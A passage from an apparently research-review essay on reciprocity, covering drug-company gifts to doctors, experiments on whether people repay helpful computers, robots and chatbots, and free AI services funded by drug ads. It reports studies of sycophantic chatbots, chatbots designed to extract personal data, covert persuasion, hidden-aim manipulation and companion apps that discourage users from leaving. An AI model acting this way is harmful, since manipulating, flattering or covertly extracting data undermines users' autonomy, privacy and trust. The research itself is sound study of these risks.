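Here $y_{pdt}$ is spending on drug $d$ by doctor $p$ in month $t$, and $D^{r}_{pdt}$ equals 1 if that month is $r$ months after the doctor first received a payment for the drug (or before it, if $r$ is negative). The term $\delta_{pd}$ absorbs any constant preference the doctor has for the drug, which the snapshot studies could not remove. The term $\delta_{dt}$ absorbs anything that changed for all doctors at once, such as a new approval. Each $\beta_r$ then measures how much spending differed from its level in the month before the payment, relative to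 doctors the company never paid.

The $\beta_r$ for the months before the payment were flat. They would have sloped upwards if companies were picking doctors whose use of the drug was already climbing. Spending jumped in the month of the payment, stayed up for about ten months and then faded. The average rise over the year was about $41 a month on a base of $1,002, or 4%.

A company could still bias the results by timing its lunches, for example by visiting just as a suitable patient turned up, but that would have to happen often to produce the jump. The design also requires a year without payments before the first one, so it leaves out doctors who regularly eat with representatives, and its results apply mainly to occasional contact.

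Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied three new blood thinners between 2014 and 2016. For each drug, about a third of family doctors and cardiologists received food, typically worth less than $40. Fewer than 1% per drug received speaking or consulting fees, with a median above $2,000. Food raised prescribing by about 5%, close to the figure from Carey, Lieber and Miller.

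The fees also affected doctors who had not received them. After a company paid a doctor a fee, each colleague who shared patients with that doctor prescribed about 2% more of the drug. The effect on a single colleague was about a twentieth of that on the paid doctor, but paid doctors had more than 60 such colleagues on average, so the combined effect on colleagues was larger. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments of all kinds raised sales of these drugs from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, with colleagues accounting for about a quarter of the increase.

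In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025) used differences in hospitals' gift policies to study how payments affect prescribing. Some teaching hospitals restrict gifts from industry, and their policies also affect how much companies give to other doctors. Doctors more exposed to these policies can therefore receive less for reasons unrelated to how much they like a drug. In a 2018 version of this work, Grennan and colleagues estimated that payments raised statin prescribing by 73%.

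The 73% estimate and the estimates of 4 or 5% measure different effects. Agha and Zeltzer point out that the larger one captures a doctor's whole relationship with companies, while theirs captures one more payment. If each payment added 4% and the effects lasted and compounded, it would take about 14 payments to reach 73%. The effects on cancer drugs did not last, so compounding can explain only part of the gap. Grennan and colleagues also found that companies aim their payments at doctors who respond strongly, so neither estimate should be applied to doctors whom no representative has visited.

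### Whether patients gained

Agha and Zeltzer found that payments did not bring doctors' prescribing of blood thinners closer to clinical guidelines. They studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes and is a common reason for prescribing these drugs. Prescriptions rose both for patients whom the guidelines recommend treating and for patients who should not have had the drugs, which is not what we would expect if lunches taught doctors something useful.

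In the cancer data, doctors treated about 6% more patients with cancer drugs after a first payment from any company, and spending on the drugs rose about 9%. The added patients were healthier than the existing ones, which alone should have lowered the average death rate. But deaths within a year did not fall detectably, and Carey and colleagues could rule out a drop of more than 0.74 percentage points. They would expect a drop of about 2 points if the marketed drugs worked as well as they did in trials.

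That comparison holds the drugs to too high a standard because it assumes that all of a paid doctor's patients would benefit, when the payment led to treatment for only about one more patient in sixteen. If only those patients gained the full benefit, the overall death rate would fall by about 0.1 or 0.2 points, too little for these data to detect. The result is good evidence against a large benefit to patients in general, but much weaker evidence about the few patients whose treatment changed.

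Grennan and colleagues see one benefit in the payments. Companies with little competition charge high prices, which keeps prescribing below the level that would be best for patients and insurers together. In their model, payments push prescribing back towards that level. A favour can therefore improve a doctor's prescribing, at least where doctors were prescribing too little. This argument does not justify a meal that leads a doctor to switch a patient from a $1 generic to an equally good brand.

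### Is it the lunch or the sales pitch?

The before-and-after studies make it likely that the visits cause some of the extra prescribing. They don't establish that doctors are returning a favour, because representatives who bring lunch also give a sales pitch, which could have the same effect.

The lack of any improvement in care counts against the idea that doctors are simply learning which drugs are best, but they may still be persuaded without feeling any debt. A representative can sell more of a drug by describing its advantages accurately and leaving out the cheaper alternative. The blood thinner study supports this reading, since a fee paid to one doctor also changed the prescribing of colleagues, who presumably heard about the drug from the paid doctor or saw it in the notes of shared patients.

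The food may also work by getting the representative more time with the doctor. A busy doctor might give a representative two minutes in a corridor but half an hour over sandwiches. To test this, researchers would need to compare visits with food to equally long visits without it, and Open Payments doesn't record visits without food. Brax and colleagues did compare studies of gifts, of representatives' visits and of industry-funded courses, and found no clear difference. But they had only six studies, and the categories overlapped because visits often included gifts.

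Habit could explain why a doctor keeps prescribing a drug after trying it once, but it cannot explain why prescribing jumps in the month of the payment. A strong habit also should not fade within a year.

Hope of further payments could reasonably explain some of the effect of speaking fees, because the fees are valuable and a company can stop paying them. It is a less plausible explanation for the effect of an inexpensive meal. In the cancer data, fewer than 10% of doctors received another payment for the same drug in the following twelve months. The doctors may have hoped for more than they received, but few people on a doctor's salary would change a cancer treatment to get another free lunch.

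Reciprocity fits the small size of the gifts and the sudden rise, but it fits the ten months less well. In the 1997 experiment by Burger and colleagues, a favour made people more compliant about five minutes later but not a week later. A debt that faded within a week could still lead a doctor to start one patient on the drug, and because cancer treatment often lasts months, that decision would keep spending up long afterwards. A debt could therefore explain a rise in new patients, which Agha and Zeltzer also measure, more directly than a rise in total spending.

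The doctor's relationship with the representative also matters. DeJong told TCTMD how hard it is to turn away a representative you have known for 15 years who is bringing lunch for the whole staff. The difficulty is partly felt indebtedness, partly liking and partly reluctance to disappoint the staff. Payment records list only the lunch, so researchers cannot use them to separate these motives.

*You Owe Me*, an experiment in Munich, removed the information, the conversation and the hope of future gifts, and the gift still swayed decisions. Part of the 4 or 5% in medicine is therefore plausibly a returned favour, but nobody can tell from these records how large that part is. An AI assistant that does a doctor's paperwork and also suggests drugs would raise the same difficulty, because it would provide help and advice together.

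### What doctors think about their own prescribing

Doctors mostly say that gifts do not affect them. Brax and colleagues, summarising earlier surveys, note that many doctors deny any influence on their prescribing, or accept that marketing may sway some doctors but not themselves. Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) asked trainee doctors at an American hospital about themselves and about other doctors. Sixty-one per cent said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. Some of the trainees must have been wrong about themselves or about other doctors, unless they were much harder to influence than the rest of the profession.

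Saito, Mukohara and colleagues (2023), in *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, surveyed 1,636 Japanese doctors by post and 1,000 members of the public online. Only 10.5% of the doctors thought that restaurant meals from drug company representatives influence prescribing, compared with 56.2% of the public. For stationery, the figures were 2.1% and 14.8%.

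The doctors seem to have been denying that representatives affect prescribing by any route, not just that doctors can be bought, so we can learn little from their answers about felt indebtedness in particular. Only 14.1% of them thought that *information* from representatives was influential, compared with 53.5% of the public, although admitting this would have been respectable and the industry itself uses it to justify the visits. The doctors did not think the meals were harmless either. Only 13.1% considered them at least somewhat appropriate, while 23.1% of the public found them acceptable.

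Neither group was in a good position to know. Members of the public do not see the prescriptions, and an online panel may not represent the country. Doctors do see them, but an effect this small would be hard for them to notice. A doctor with 25 patients on a drug who prescribes 4% more of it has one extra patient, and will have had a medical reason for that prescription too. Most of these doctors could be sincere in their answers. For the same reason, asking users whether an assistant's favours had swayed them would probably miss an effect this small.

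## Experiments on whether people repay computers, robots and chatbots

People who get help from a machine may not think that anybody has done them a favour, so they may not feel obliged to return one. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people return favours to machines by having computers, robots and chatbots help them and then ask them for something.

### One computer helps and another one asks

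Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed. Half the people got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, a computer asked for help building a colour palette to match human vision, and people could do as many colour comparisons as they liked. Half did this on the same computer as before, and the other half moved to an identical one.

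After a useful search, people made 11.0 comparisons on average for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for the other one. They also worked longer for the helpful computer (104 seconds versus 60) and got more of the answers right.

This same-agent test compared people who had all received equally good help, so a better mood or a general wish to be useful should have benefited both computers equally.

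People might also work more simply because they are already settled at a computer and don't have to move. The groups with mediocre search results help to deal with this. If $H$ is the average amount of work after a useful search and $M$ is the average after a mediocre one, the full comparison is

$$(H_{\text{same}} - H_{\text{other}}) - (M_{\text{same}} - M_{\text{other}})$$

After a helpful search, people did 5.1 more comparisons for the computer that had helped them than for a different one. Some of that gap may reflect the convenience of staying at the same computer, but convenience should add the same amount to the gap after a poor search, so subtracting the second gap from the first removes it. Fogg and Nass found that the resulting difference was statistically significant. However, people may also punish a computer for a poor search by doing fewer comparisons for it than for a different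 one. That would make the second gap negative and the resulting difference larger, so the result may reflect punishment as well as reward.

There was some sign of such retaliation. After a mediocre search, people made more mistakes when working for the computer that had done the search than for an identical one, and they were in a worse mood. Fogg and Nass report no matching drop in comparisons made or time spent, so people may have been irritated and careless without trying to get even. They advise designers to bring in a different agent after a failure, so that users don't hold the failure against the new one. They also suggest that a system may earn a return without doing extra work, because designers could present its ordinary work as a favour.

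The test does not isolate felt indebtedness, because people may have liked the helpful computer more or expected its colour project to turn out better. Those who worked for the computer that had helped them were also happier than those who worked for an identical one, which looks more like gratitude or liking than debt. The favour they returned was small, about 44 extra seconds of work. Some of the printed statistics are also inconsistent, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence is. One test result, for example, implies far greater significance than the level printed beside it.

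### Attempts to repeat the result

*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar experiment with 61 psychology students in Utah. The students ranked seven objects by how useful they would be for desert survival, and a computer then offered to look up more information. The helpful version appeared to search 647 database entries, provided relevant facts and gave the student 47 points out of 50. The unhelpful version stopped after 89 entries, provided trivia such as the early sales history of flashlights and gave the student 13 points. The computer then asked the student to rank sets of colours by brightness for as long as they were willing.

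Students did not do significantly more of this for the helpful computer than for the unhelpful one. There was no second computer, so the experiment could not test whether students would do more for the computer that had helped them than for a different one. Comparing a helpful computer with an unhelpful one captures both reward for help and retaliation for poor help, which should have made a difference easier to find.

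Even so, the result is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. Gerritsen and colleagues removed seven students who had done far more colour rankings than the rest, and they don't report which version of the computer those students had used. If most of them had used the helpful one, removing them could have hidden an effect. The remaining 54 students still varied widely, with an average of 10.9 rankings and a standard deviation of 11.5. With 24 students in one group and 30 in the other, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about nine rankings. The difference between the two helpful conditions in 1997 was only about five comparisons.

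One other result does suggest that the students weren't treating the computer as a person. Agreeable people tend to return favours more, but here the more agreeable students did less for the helpful computer. The group had about two dozen students, though, so this could easily be chance.

Both experiments grew out of the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to a computer that gives social cues, even when they know it is a machine. Its proponents thought that experience with computers would not weaken the effect. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating one of the theory's founding experiments, on politeness. In the original, published in 1994, people rated a computer tutor more favourably when they gave the ratings on the tutor's own computer than on an identical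 one next door (5.6 against 4.5 out of 10). In the repeat, with 132 people, the average was 5.7 on both. Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new.

The politeness experiment involved no favour and no request, so it doesn't directly contradict Fogg and Nass. Heyselaar also points out that people may now assume that computers share everything through the cloud, and so may have been polite to both computers. The averages fit this explanation, because ratings on the second computer rose to the "polite" level from the original study while those on the first hardly changed. But students in different countries, three decades apart, may use rating scales differently.

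This problem is worse with chatbots. The same model answers in every browser window, so a user may not think of a second copy as a stranger. If people repaid both copies equally, a same-agent test would show no effect even though they felt indebted.

Researchers disagree about whether results from desktop computers apply to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat language models socially, because the models are still new and give much richer social cues than desktop computers did. *One size fits all?*, a study of robots, presents a more sceptical view. Its participants did not show robots the same consideration people show other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

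### A robot that lost on purpose

Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016), in *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, had 60 people play 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a small humanoid robot. Players earned 50 cents for each round they won. The robot cheated in favour of half the players, changing its hand about five times so that it lost, which raised their winnings by 20–25%. Afterwards the robot asked each player to help with a deliberately boring job, describing pictures to it one by one from a pile of 150.

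Of the 60 players, 57 agreed to help the robot. But those who had received extra money from it described 5.5 pictures on average, compared with 10.1 for the others. The players who got the extra money also rated the robot as slightly more likeable.

The robot's wording seems to have mattered. During certain rounds, it said "Enjoy the extra money" in some games and "I need your help later" in others. When it said it would need help, players described about 4 pictures after the extra wins and 13 without them. When it said "Enjoy the extra money", they described about 7 in either case, so the whole drop came from the games in which the robot had mentioned needing help. Players may have resented an obvious attempt to buy their help, although the decision makers in Munich also recognised the gift's purpose and still favoured the giver. Each combination had only 15 players, and the number of pictures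 varied a lot between players, so a few unusually patient people could have produced part of the pattern.

Players may also have taken the extra wins for a fault in the robot. The experimenters had told them firmly to stick to the rules, which the robot then broke. In the questionnaire, 11 of the 30 players who had received extra wins mentioned the robot's odd behaviour. Of these, five were confused by it, two were disappointed, two thought it was kind, and two mentioned wanting, or feeling obliged, to return the help. Sandoval and colleagues cite earlier research in which people cooperated less with a robot that seemed faulty.

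By cheating, the robot gave away the experimenters' money. An assistant that fills in a tax form correctly does what people expect, and they have no reason to doubt that it works. The experiment is therefore some evidence that clumsy favours can backfire, but much weaker evidence about how people respond to competent help.

### Giving way as a favour

Giving way in a disagreement can also be a favour, and a machine can do it at no cost. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, tested whether people return it. Participants saw dots on a screen, marked where they thought the first one had been, and then saw a partner's answer to the same question. On some turns they could move their own answer towards the partner's, and on others they watched the partner revise. The researchers measured

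$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{distance moved towards the partner's answer}}{\text{original distance between the two answers}}$$

so that 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means adopting the partner's answer completely. The partner was really a computer program. Its first answers were equally accurate throughout, but it gave way a lot in some parts of the experiment and very little in others.

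Participants who believed the partner was human moved further towards a partner who gave way to them. In one version, where a single partner changed its behaviour partway through, the average difference in influence was between 0.05 and 0.08. Participants did not rate the yielding partner as more accurate, so they seem to have been reciprocating.

Mahmoodi and colleagues told another group that the partner was a computer, and the difference disappeared, with most people leaning slightly the other way. This group followed the partner more overall than the people who thought it was human (0.42 against 0.34), but apparently saw no need to reward it for taking their advice.

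*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) compared a humanoid robot with a computer. One group met the robot, which moved and spoke to them, and then judged distances on a tablet alongside it. The other group had a computer as its partner. At first people followed the robot more than the computer (0.35 against 0.26), although both partners' answers came from the same program. Neither partner gained influence by giving way. In both groups, people followed the yielding partner slightly less than the unyielding one, but the difference was not significant.

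Participants may have followed the robot partly because they didn't want to snub a considerate partner. When it gave way a lot, their own first estimates became less accurate, which Zonca and colleagues interpret as a loss of faith in the robot as something to learn from. Yet their final answers, which they thought the robot could see, moved no less towards the robot's. They followed it less once they learned that it had no more turns to come. People partnered with a computer showed no significant drop, but the two groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that people are polite to robots for the sake of a continuing relationship.

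At most, this courtesy prevented a drop in how much people followed the robot. A chatbot that gives in whenever a user objects is therefore unlikely to make the user more willing to defer to it in a later disagreement, and it might look less competent.

Praise may also count as a favour. Fogg and Nass mention earlier research in which people responded to flattery from computers much as they do to flattery from humans. In a more recent experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants gave their side of a situation from their own lives and discussed it live with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to be sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable and flattering, or not to be. Sycophancy made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on AI.

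Dependence on a chatbot is good for the deployer's business, but it is weak evidence that users feel indebted, because people may return to a flattering chatbot just because they like it.

### Taking advantage of generous machines

In economic games, repaying a machine costs people money. In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or take a risk and let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player. Letting the second player decide is a favour, because it makes them better off whatever they choose. Returning the favour costs them 30 points, or about 60 US cents in these experiments.

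In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had Americans play against a person or an AI that cooperated as often as people did. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in Japan. The table shows how many second players chose the equal outcome after the first player trusted them.

| Country | First player was human | First player was AI |
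|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The Americans did not expect machines to behave badly. As first players, they trusted the AI about as often as they trusted people (78% against 74%), but they did not return the trust when it came from a machine. *Ophelia Deroy*, the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the 2021 research, describes the same pattern across nine experiments and five kinds of game. In Japan, the gap between how participants treated humans and AI was small and not statistically significant.

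Afterwards the players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had taken everything from the AI, Americans reported almost no guilt (0.7 on average), while Japanese players reported a moderate amount (2.5). Guilt is one of the two components of indebtedness in Gao and colleagues' model, so these ratings are some of the most direct evidence on whether people feel they owe a machine anything. The answer seems to depend on where they live. The ratings are an imperfect measure, because players gave them only after seeing the result, and those who would have felt worst had probably already chosen to share.

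The players, even those who take favours seriously, may also have thought that leaving an AI with no points would hurt nobody, because it can't spend them. A subscription to an assistant does pay the company that deploys it, but these games don't show whether users would feel more obliged to a company than to a program with no use for money.

Newer experiments with language models have found broadly similar results. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, review several of them, including one in which people returned a language model's cooperation less often than people usually return each other's. Researchers call the shortfall in cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents built on language models could avoid this penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting altruistically.

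People may judge selfishness more harshly in a machine than in a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,658 people judged the behaviour of humans and of language models acting for humans. They judged keeping more than half of the money to be less appropriate when a language model made the choice. They did not consider it more appropriate to reject a low offer when it came from a machine. But the paper also describes an earlier experiment with real choices, in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than those from a person.

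If people reward generosity less from machines than from other people but punish meanness from both equally, a deployer could lose more goodwill by cutting a free service than it gained by offering it.

### Help that feels like a threat

Help from a colleague can be embarrassing because it may suggest that you can't do your job. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor helped them, with or without being asked. Participants then rated how much the helper made them question their competence, which Harari and Amir call self-threat.

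| Help | From a colleague | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Not requested | 2.83 | 2.70 |

Workers found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from AI or a person. They found requested help more threatening from AI than from a person, and were less willing to accept it from AI. In a second study of 571 workers, an AI add-on for presentations either offered help or produced a draft without asking. Workers found both more threatening than help they had requested, with no significant difference between the two.

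Harari and Amir think the norm of reciprocity protects people from humiliation when they ask a colleague for help, because colleagues help each other in turn, whereas people have no such exchange with an AI. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not measure reciprocity or indebtedness. Workers might equally dislike requested AI help because it suggests that a machine could replace them. The participants also only imagined the situation, and people who use an assistant every day may no longer mind asking it for help.

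The result matters for gifts because the favours in the classic experiments were mostly unrequested, like the soft drink from Regan's confederate. If an assistant did unrequested work to create a debt, some users might instead feel belittled and want less to do with it. A baker who asks an assistant to sort invoices should feel less threatened, but may then see the work as a service that the product is supposed to provide.

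Some people may turn to AI because they don't expect to owe it anything. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that people who used language models for work tasks were less inclined to ask colleagues for help. One possible reason is that an AI won't want a favour back, as a colleague may, but AI is also faster and always available. The paper cites a study that looks more directly at how seeking help with AI affects employees' indebtedness and autonomy.

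### Chatbots that ask for personal data

Research on privacy comes closest to testing a modern chatbot that does someone a favour and then makes a request. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four ways of behaving. People could talk about whatever they liked and did not know that the researchers were studying how much personal information they gave away. Afterwards they rated the chatbot, and the researchers used software to count the personal details in each conversation.

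| Chatbot | Behaviour | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally and rarely asked for personal details | Fewest | Low |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most | High |
| User-benefit | Answered the user's request, then asked | About as many as direct | High |
| Reciprocal | Answered and asked, with added emotional support | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lowest of the three that asked |

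The user-benefit chatbot did a small favour before every request, but it did no better than the direct chatbot at obtaining details. If people repay chatbots for help, it should have obtained more. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that it would obtain the most of all.

The direct chatbots often helped first too, which weakens this comparison. In 54.1% of cases, they answered the user's request before asking for personal details, without being instructed to. If the user-benefit chatbots always helped first, the two groups differed in fewer than half of the conversations, so any real effect of helping first would have appeared at less than half its true size. With about 125 people for each type of chatbot, the researchers could still have detected a large effect, but they might have missed a small one.

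Helping first may have made the questions less uncomfortable. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with direct chatbots and in 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots. Zhan and colleagues don't report whether that difference is statistically significant, and the lower discomfort did not lead people to reveal more.

An answer from a chatbot may not count as a favour, because users expect a chatbot to answer, and this one did so at every turn. One user who wanted career advice was annoyed when the chatbot asked for their name and age instead of asking about their skills. This user seems to have regarded good advice as the chatbot's job and the questions as a distraction from it. A favour beyond what users expect might work differently, as it did for the shop managers who were surprised to receive toothpaste.

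Zhan and colleagues call the fourth chatbot "reciprocal", but they use the word for much more than returning favours. Like the user-benefit chatbot, it answered requests and asked for details. It also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, reassured users that their feelings were valid, avoided judging them and promised confidentiality. Any of these could make someone talk more freely. For instance, a promise of confidentiality gives people a reason to think that talking is safe, and a story about somebody else may prompt a similar story in return without creating a debt.

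The three inquisitive chatbots asked for personal details about equally often, but the reciprocal one obtained fewer. Zhan and colleagues still consider it clearly the best of the three, because people trusted it as much as the benign chatbot and saw it as less of a privacy risk than the direct and user-benefit ones. They also lied to it less. The researchers compared what some participants had told the chatbots with the recruitment company's data on them, and confirmed 40 cases of false information among people who had admitted giving it. The reciprocal chatbot accounted for 10% of these cases, compared with 40% for the direct one and 42.5% for the user-benefit one. The counts of details obtained include false ones, so the reciprocal chatbot's disadvantage in true details was probably smaller than it appears.

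Users described the chatbot as friendly and supportive. One said its polite, kind manner was reassuring, so the personal questions didn't really bother them. A few found the stories fake, and one asked why it needed the information when it was "just an AI". These comments are about comfort and trust, and don't suggest that people felt they had to give something back. The questionnaire included a scale for participants' general attitude to reciprocity, but this served to check that the groups were similar before they used the chatbots, not to measure whether people felt indebted afterwards.

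Zhan and colleagues also tried an ordinary form that offered a more personalised conversation in exchange for personal details. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on it, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to an inquisitive chatbot. People saw the form before the chatbot had done anything for them, and questions in a conversation are harder to ignore than boxes on a form, so the gap can't be attributed to gratitude or debt.

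Some participants revealed details about friends or relatives as well as about themselves. This reduced the friends' and relatives' privacy, whether the participants were repaying the chatbot or had just got carried away by a pleasant conversation.

### Compliance when nobody has done a favour

People will often give up money to follow a rule set by an AI system that has done nothing for them. Suri and colleagues showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared at a rate of one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed into a plus sign, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule or benefited from it. It was followed by 63.9% of participants who believed that another person had chosen it and 64.3% of those who believed that ChatGPT had.

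Americans treated humans and AI very differently in the trust game, but here they made no distinction. People may follow a rule because it is a rule, whoever wrote it, but return a favour for the sake of whoever did it. Or participants may have been obeying the researchers, who presented the rule in both versions. In either case, an experimenter who had ChatGPT do people a favour first, and then found that 64% of them followed its rule, might credit the favour with compliance that would have happened anyway.

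Suri and colleagues also asked how close people felt to whoever had set the rule. Those who felt closer were more likely to follow the rule when they thought others would follow it or expected them to, and this was equally true whether ChatGPT or a person had set it. The researchers did not vary closeness, so they can't say it caused the compliance. If it did, a friendly assistant could influence users who feel close to it even if they feel no debt.

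Chatbots also seem able to manipulate people without doing them a favour. In the 2025 experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden aim moved towards worse options more often than people who talked to a neutral one. Giving the chatbot an explicit set of psychological tactics made it no more effective than the hidden aim alone.

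Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Good arguments suited to each person could explain this, even if donors felt no obligation. A donation after a conversation with an AI is therefore evidence of a returned favour only if the researchers also vary whether the AI has helped the donor.

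Longer contact does not necessarily make an AI more persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If weeks of use had made users feel much goodwill towards the chatbot, one might expect them to have given more weight to what it said. But it never openly asked them for anything, and people who wouldn't change their minds about economic policy to repay a favour might still agree to a subscription.

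## Chatbots in use: free services, favours and appeals to guilt

Favours in laboratory experiments are brief, such as a web search, a game or half an hour of chat. Commercial chatbots help the same users for months, often for free, and some of these users choose software for a school, award public contracts or prescribe drugs.

### What deployers give away

Anyone can use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for free within limits. These users mostly decide for themselves, and the deployers hope some of them will subscribe. A free plan that has existed for years is unlikely to create much loyalty, because users have come to expect it.

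Some offers are limited to particular groups. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year, Anthropic matched the price for Claude, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. The same month, Google offered university students in several countries a free year of its paid plan. In November 2025, OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free to American schoolteachers until June 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic also give free credits for their models to outside researchers, including some who study whether the models are safe.

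| Who receives the offer | Whom they decide for | What the deployer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Themselves | Subscriptions, data, political support |
| Students | Themselves, and later their employers | Habits that last into working life |
| Teachers | Pupils and schools | A contract with the school, and pupils who know the product |
| Officials | The public | Full-price contracts, friendlier regulation |
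| Researchers | Readers and regulators who rely on their findings | Milder criticism, more research that uses the product |
| Clinicians | Patients | Advertising income, contracts with hospitals |

The officials are a poor parallel to doctors because a $1 licence saves money for the agency, and the official who later negotiates the full-price contract gains little personally. In the Swiss toothpaste experiment, ordinary staff bought no more after receiving a gift, and most of them apparently didn't keep such gifts for themselves.

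Researchers are a better parallel, because the credits pay for their own projects. They may also want more credits next year, which gives them a reason to avoid harsh conclusions even if they feel no debt. But some could not afford to test the models without credits, so a company might face even less criticism if it stopped giving them out.

### Free assistants for doctors, paid for by drug ads

OpenEvidence, an American company founded in 2022, runs an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature for free. The company makes its money by selling advertising space to drug companies, MedCity News (2026) reported. One of its investors told the site that the US market for digital drug advertising is worth $20–25 billion a year, and that more questions from doctors mean more space to sell. By October 2026 investors valued the company at $15 billion (Stenlund, 2026,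 *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*).

The most detailed usage figures come from a study in the medical journal JAMA, which the French-language site iamedicale.org summarised in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Between January 2024 and June 2026, more than 950,000 American clinicians asked the OpenEvidence service 271 million questions. Monthly users rose from 355 to over 703,000, and 90% of users returned the following month. A third of the questions were about treatment. Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company.

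OpenEvidence keeps adding free services. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence releases AI-integrated dialer feature to expand its reach with clinicians* describes a free calling and messaging tool with unlimited minutes. In December 2026, the company announced that any US hospital could build the service into its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Three large health systems, Cedars-Sinai, Mount Sinai and Sutter Health, had already adopted the version with ads without a pilot, according to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians*. The company was also developing a paid version without ads for large systems.

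In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises that advertisers will never influence its answers. The company says it marks ads clearly and that its answer and ad systems are "fully unconnected". The policy bans ads for alcohol, tobacco, weapons and gambling, among other things. It permits "native" ads, a format that usually imitates the content around it, and ads that lead to sponsored areas within OpenEvidence. The company can change these rules at any time.

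A drug company representative brings lunch and makes the sales pitch, so a doctor who feels indebted knows whose favour to return. OpenEvidence does the favour by providing a free tool, while its advertisers make the pitch. A grateful doctor could return the favour by continuing to use OpenEvidence or recommending it to a hospital, which need not harm any patient. For patients to be harmed, the doctor's goodwill would have to extend to the advertisers, or the answers would have to favour the advertisers' drugs. The company's policy rules out biased answers, but it doesn't affect how doctors feel about the advertisers who pay for the tool.

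The timing suits the advertisers better than lunch does, because a doctor who asks about a treatment is probably about to choose one and may see the ad while the service is helping. Any feeling of debt would still be fresh, since the request comes almost immediately after the favour. However, an ad at that moment would also work well on a doctor who felt no debt.

OpenEvidence said in a July 2026 press release that it had never paid doctors or given them incentives to use the service. Even if that is true, the service is itself a benefit, and a tool that saves time every day is probably worth more to a doctor than an occasional $20 meal.

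No published study has measured whether OpenEvidence or its ads change what doctors prescribe. The JAMA study did not examine whether the answers were accurate or how they affected patients. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak notes a wider lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether such tools improve patients' health.

Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes an experiment at Mount Sinai's medical school in which 12 AI models chose treatments for 33 clinical cases. The models received each case either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. Across 258,559 responses, they chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Many of the switches were between appropriate treatments, and the ads did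 not clearly lead models to recommend plainly worse drugs. In a sample of written answers, the models mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

This was not reciprocity, since nobody had done the models a favour, but a doctor who followed such a model's advice could pass the advertiser's influence on to patients. OpenEvidence would avoid this problem if, as the company says, its answering system never receives the ads.

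### Companion apps that object when users leave

OpenEvidence does not ask doctors for anything in return. Some companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, do make personal appeals to their users. These apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and ads, so most of them gain when people stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times with each app, and two people classified the replies.

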